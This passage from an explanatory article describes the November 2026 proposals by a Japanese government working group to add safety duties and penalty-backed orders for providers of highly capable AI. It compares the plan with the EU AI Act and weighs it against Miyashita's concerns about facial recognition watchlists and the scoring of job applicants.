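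The finding weakens the assumption that business wants no rules while the public wants many. It doesn't show whether Japan should follow the EU's approach or keep its own, because guidelines, like statutes, can be risk-based. People who agree that riskier AI deserves stricter rules may still disagree about whether software that ranks job applicants is risky. The study appeared in November 2024, six months before Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, so it cannot show whether either group thinks the Act is enough.

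### The November 2026 proposals

The government has since moved towards binding rules for a fairly small class of AI. In its second Basic AI Plan, in July 2026, the cabinet promised a "proactive and constant" review of the system, including the AI Promotion Act. A seven-member working group first met on 28 October. Shishido chairs it, and the other members, who do not include Miyashita, come from universities, law firms, an AI company and the business federation Keidanren.

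日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) ("Government Working Group Drafts Safety Duties and Penalty-Backed Orders for High-Performance AI") describes the working group's first two meetings. The group's brief cites growing concern that someone could misuse highly capable AI, or that it could behave unexpectedly, with grave danger to life. At the first meeting, members criticized Article 16. One said that its voluntary information-gathering worked only in some places, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another pointed out that the article assumes an infringement has already occurred, so it is doubtful whether the government can demand a report when there is only a risk of infringement.

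At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a draft that classifies AI by whether a system exceeds a certain level of capability and whether it poses one of a set of specified risks. They saw a strong need for hard law only where both conditions hold. Existing statutes and guidelines would cover everything else. The new duties would fall mainly on those who provide AI as a service, since officials judged that existing laws do not cover them adequately. The draft would rely mainly on criminal law, industry laws and soft law to regulate those who only use AI.

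The draft has four parts:

- a duty on providers that meet the criteria to take safety measures against the specified risks
- reports from providers to the government, so that it can collect information about those risks
- a government power to recommend that a provider take the necessary measures
- a power to issue stronger orders, with penalties for disobeying them

Members' doubts were mostly practical. Some did not want AI law to cover risks that data protection or industry law could handle. Some feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the duties applied to them. Others worried that the rules would mostly burden domestic firms if Japan could not enforce them abroad. This last concern is serious because many of the most capable models come from foreign companies. Three of the six firms the group heard from on 11 November were Japanese (NTT, Sakana AI and SB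 Intuitions). The others were Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI.

By 27 November the plan had become the outline of a bill. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Jiji gives no amounts for the penalties. The government had not yet finalised the bill or submitted it to Parliament, so the duties and penalties could still change.

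### How the plan compares with the AI Act

The closest European parallel is the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. California and some other American states set the threshold for "frontier" models ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Japan has not settled on a measure. A member of the working group argued that the computation needed will fall over time, so the law should also test what a model can do. That is sensible, because a fixed computation threshold will miss dangerous models trained with less computation. But with a capability test, a company may not know whether the law covers its model until it has built and tested it.

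Much of the AI Act has no counterpart in the Japanese plan, because its duties depend on what someone uses a system for.

| | Japan's plan, November 2026 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the binding rules | High capability combined with a specified risk | Capability for the most advanced models; the use for prohibited and high-risk systems |
| Who has duties | Mainly providers of advanced AI services | Providers, and also organisations that use high-risk systems |
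| Consequence of a breach | Recommendation or order; penalties for disobeying an order | Fines for the breach itself |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Existing laws and guidelines | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| A railway's own facial recognition watchlist | Existing laws and guidelines | Probably high-risk duties from December 2027, alongside the GDPR |

The row on consequences may prove important. If the AI bill makes a recommendation the normal precondition for an order, as the old APPI did, a company could breach its safety duty, receive a recommendation, then comply and pay no penalty. The working group discussed emergency orders and direct penalties for cases involving public safety, which would avoid this problem.

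The railway example also shows that the AI Act is less absolute than Miyashita's remark. The Act's ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces concerns law enforcement, so a private railway's own watchlist would probably count as a high-risk use, which the Act allows under conditions. The GDPR is stricter, allowing data on criminal convictions to be processed only under official control or where legislation specifically authorises it. A Japanese legislator who wanted to write "never" into law would learn more from that provision than from most of the AI Act.

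### Which of Miyashita's concerns the plan would meet

The plan would do little about the concerns Miyashita has raised. He objects to private companies registering ex-prisoners' faces, but this doesn't require a frontier model, and ordinary recognition software would fall below any plausible capability threshold. He is also concerned about sorting people and treating them as instruments, which doesn't require a frontier model either. A modest statistical model is enough to predict which students will turn down a job, as Rikunabi's operator did. A duty to prevent cyberattacks might protect the students' data from thieves, but the company holding the data could still score them.

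The plan does somewhat more for human responsibility. Providers of the most capable systems would have a legal duty to make them safe, and the government would know which provider to give orders to if one failed in that duty. This would make a company responsible for the safety of its product, but none of the four parts of the draft requires a person to answer for a particular decision, as Miyashita's preferred reading of Article 14 does.

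The separate panel on AI liability, which Shishido also chairs, is closer to Miyashita's question. It first met on 24 November, and its twelve experts are examining who should be held responsible when an AI agent causes harm and how victims should get relief. The state minister responsible, Akihisa Shiozaki, told them that the aim was to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility". But the panel could improve compensation after the event without requiring human control over a decision before it takes effect. It hopes to report as early as June 2027.
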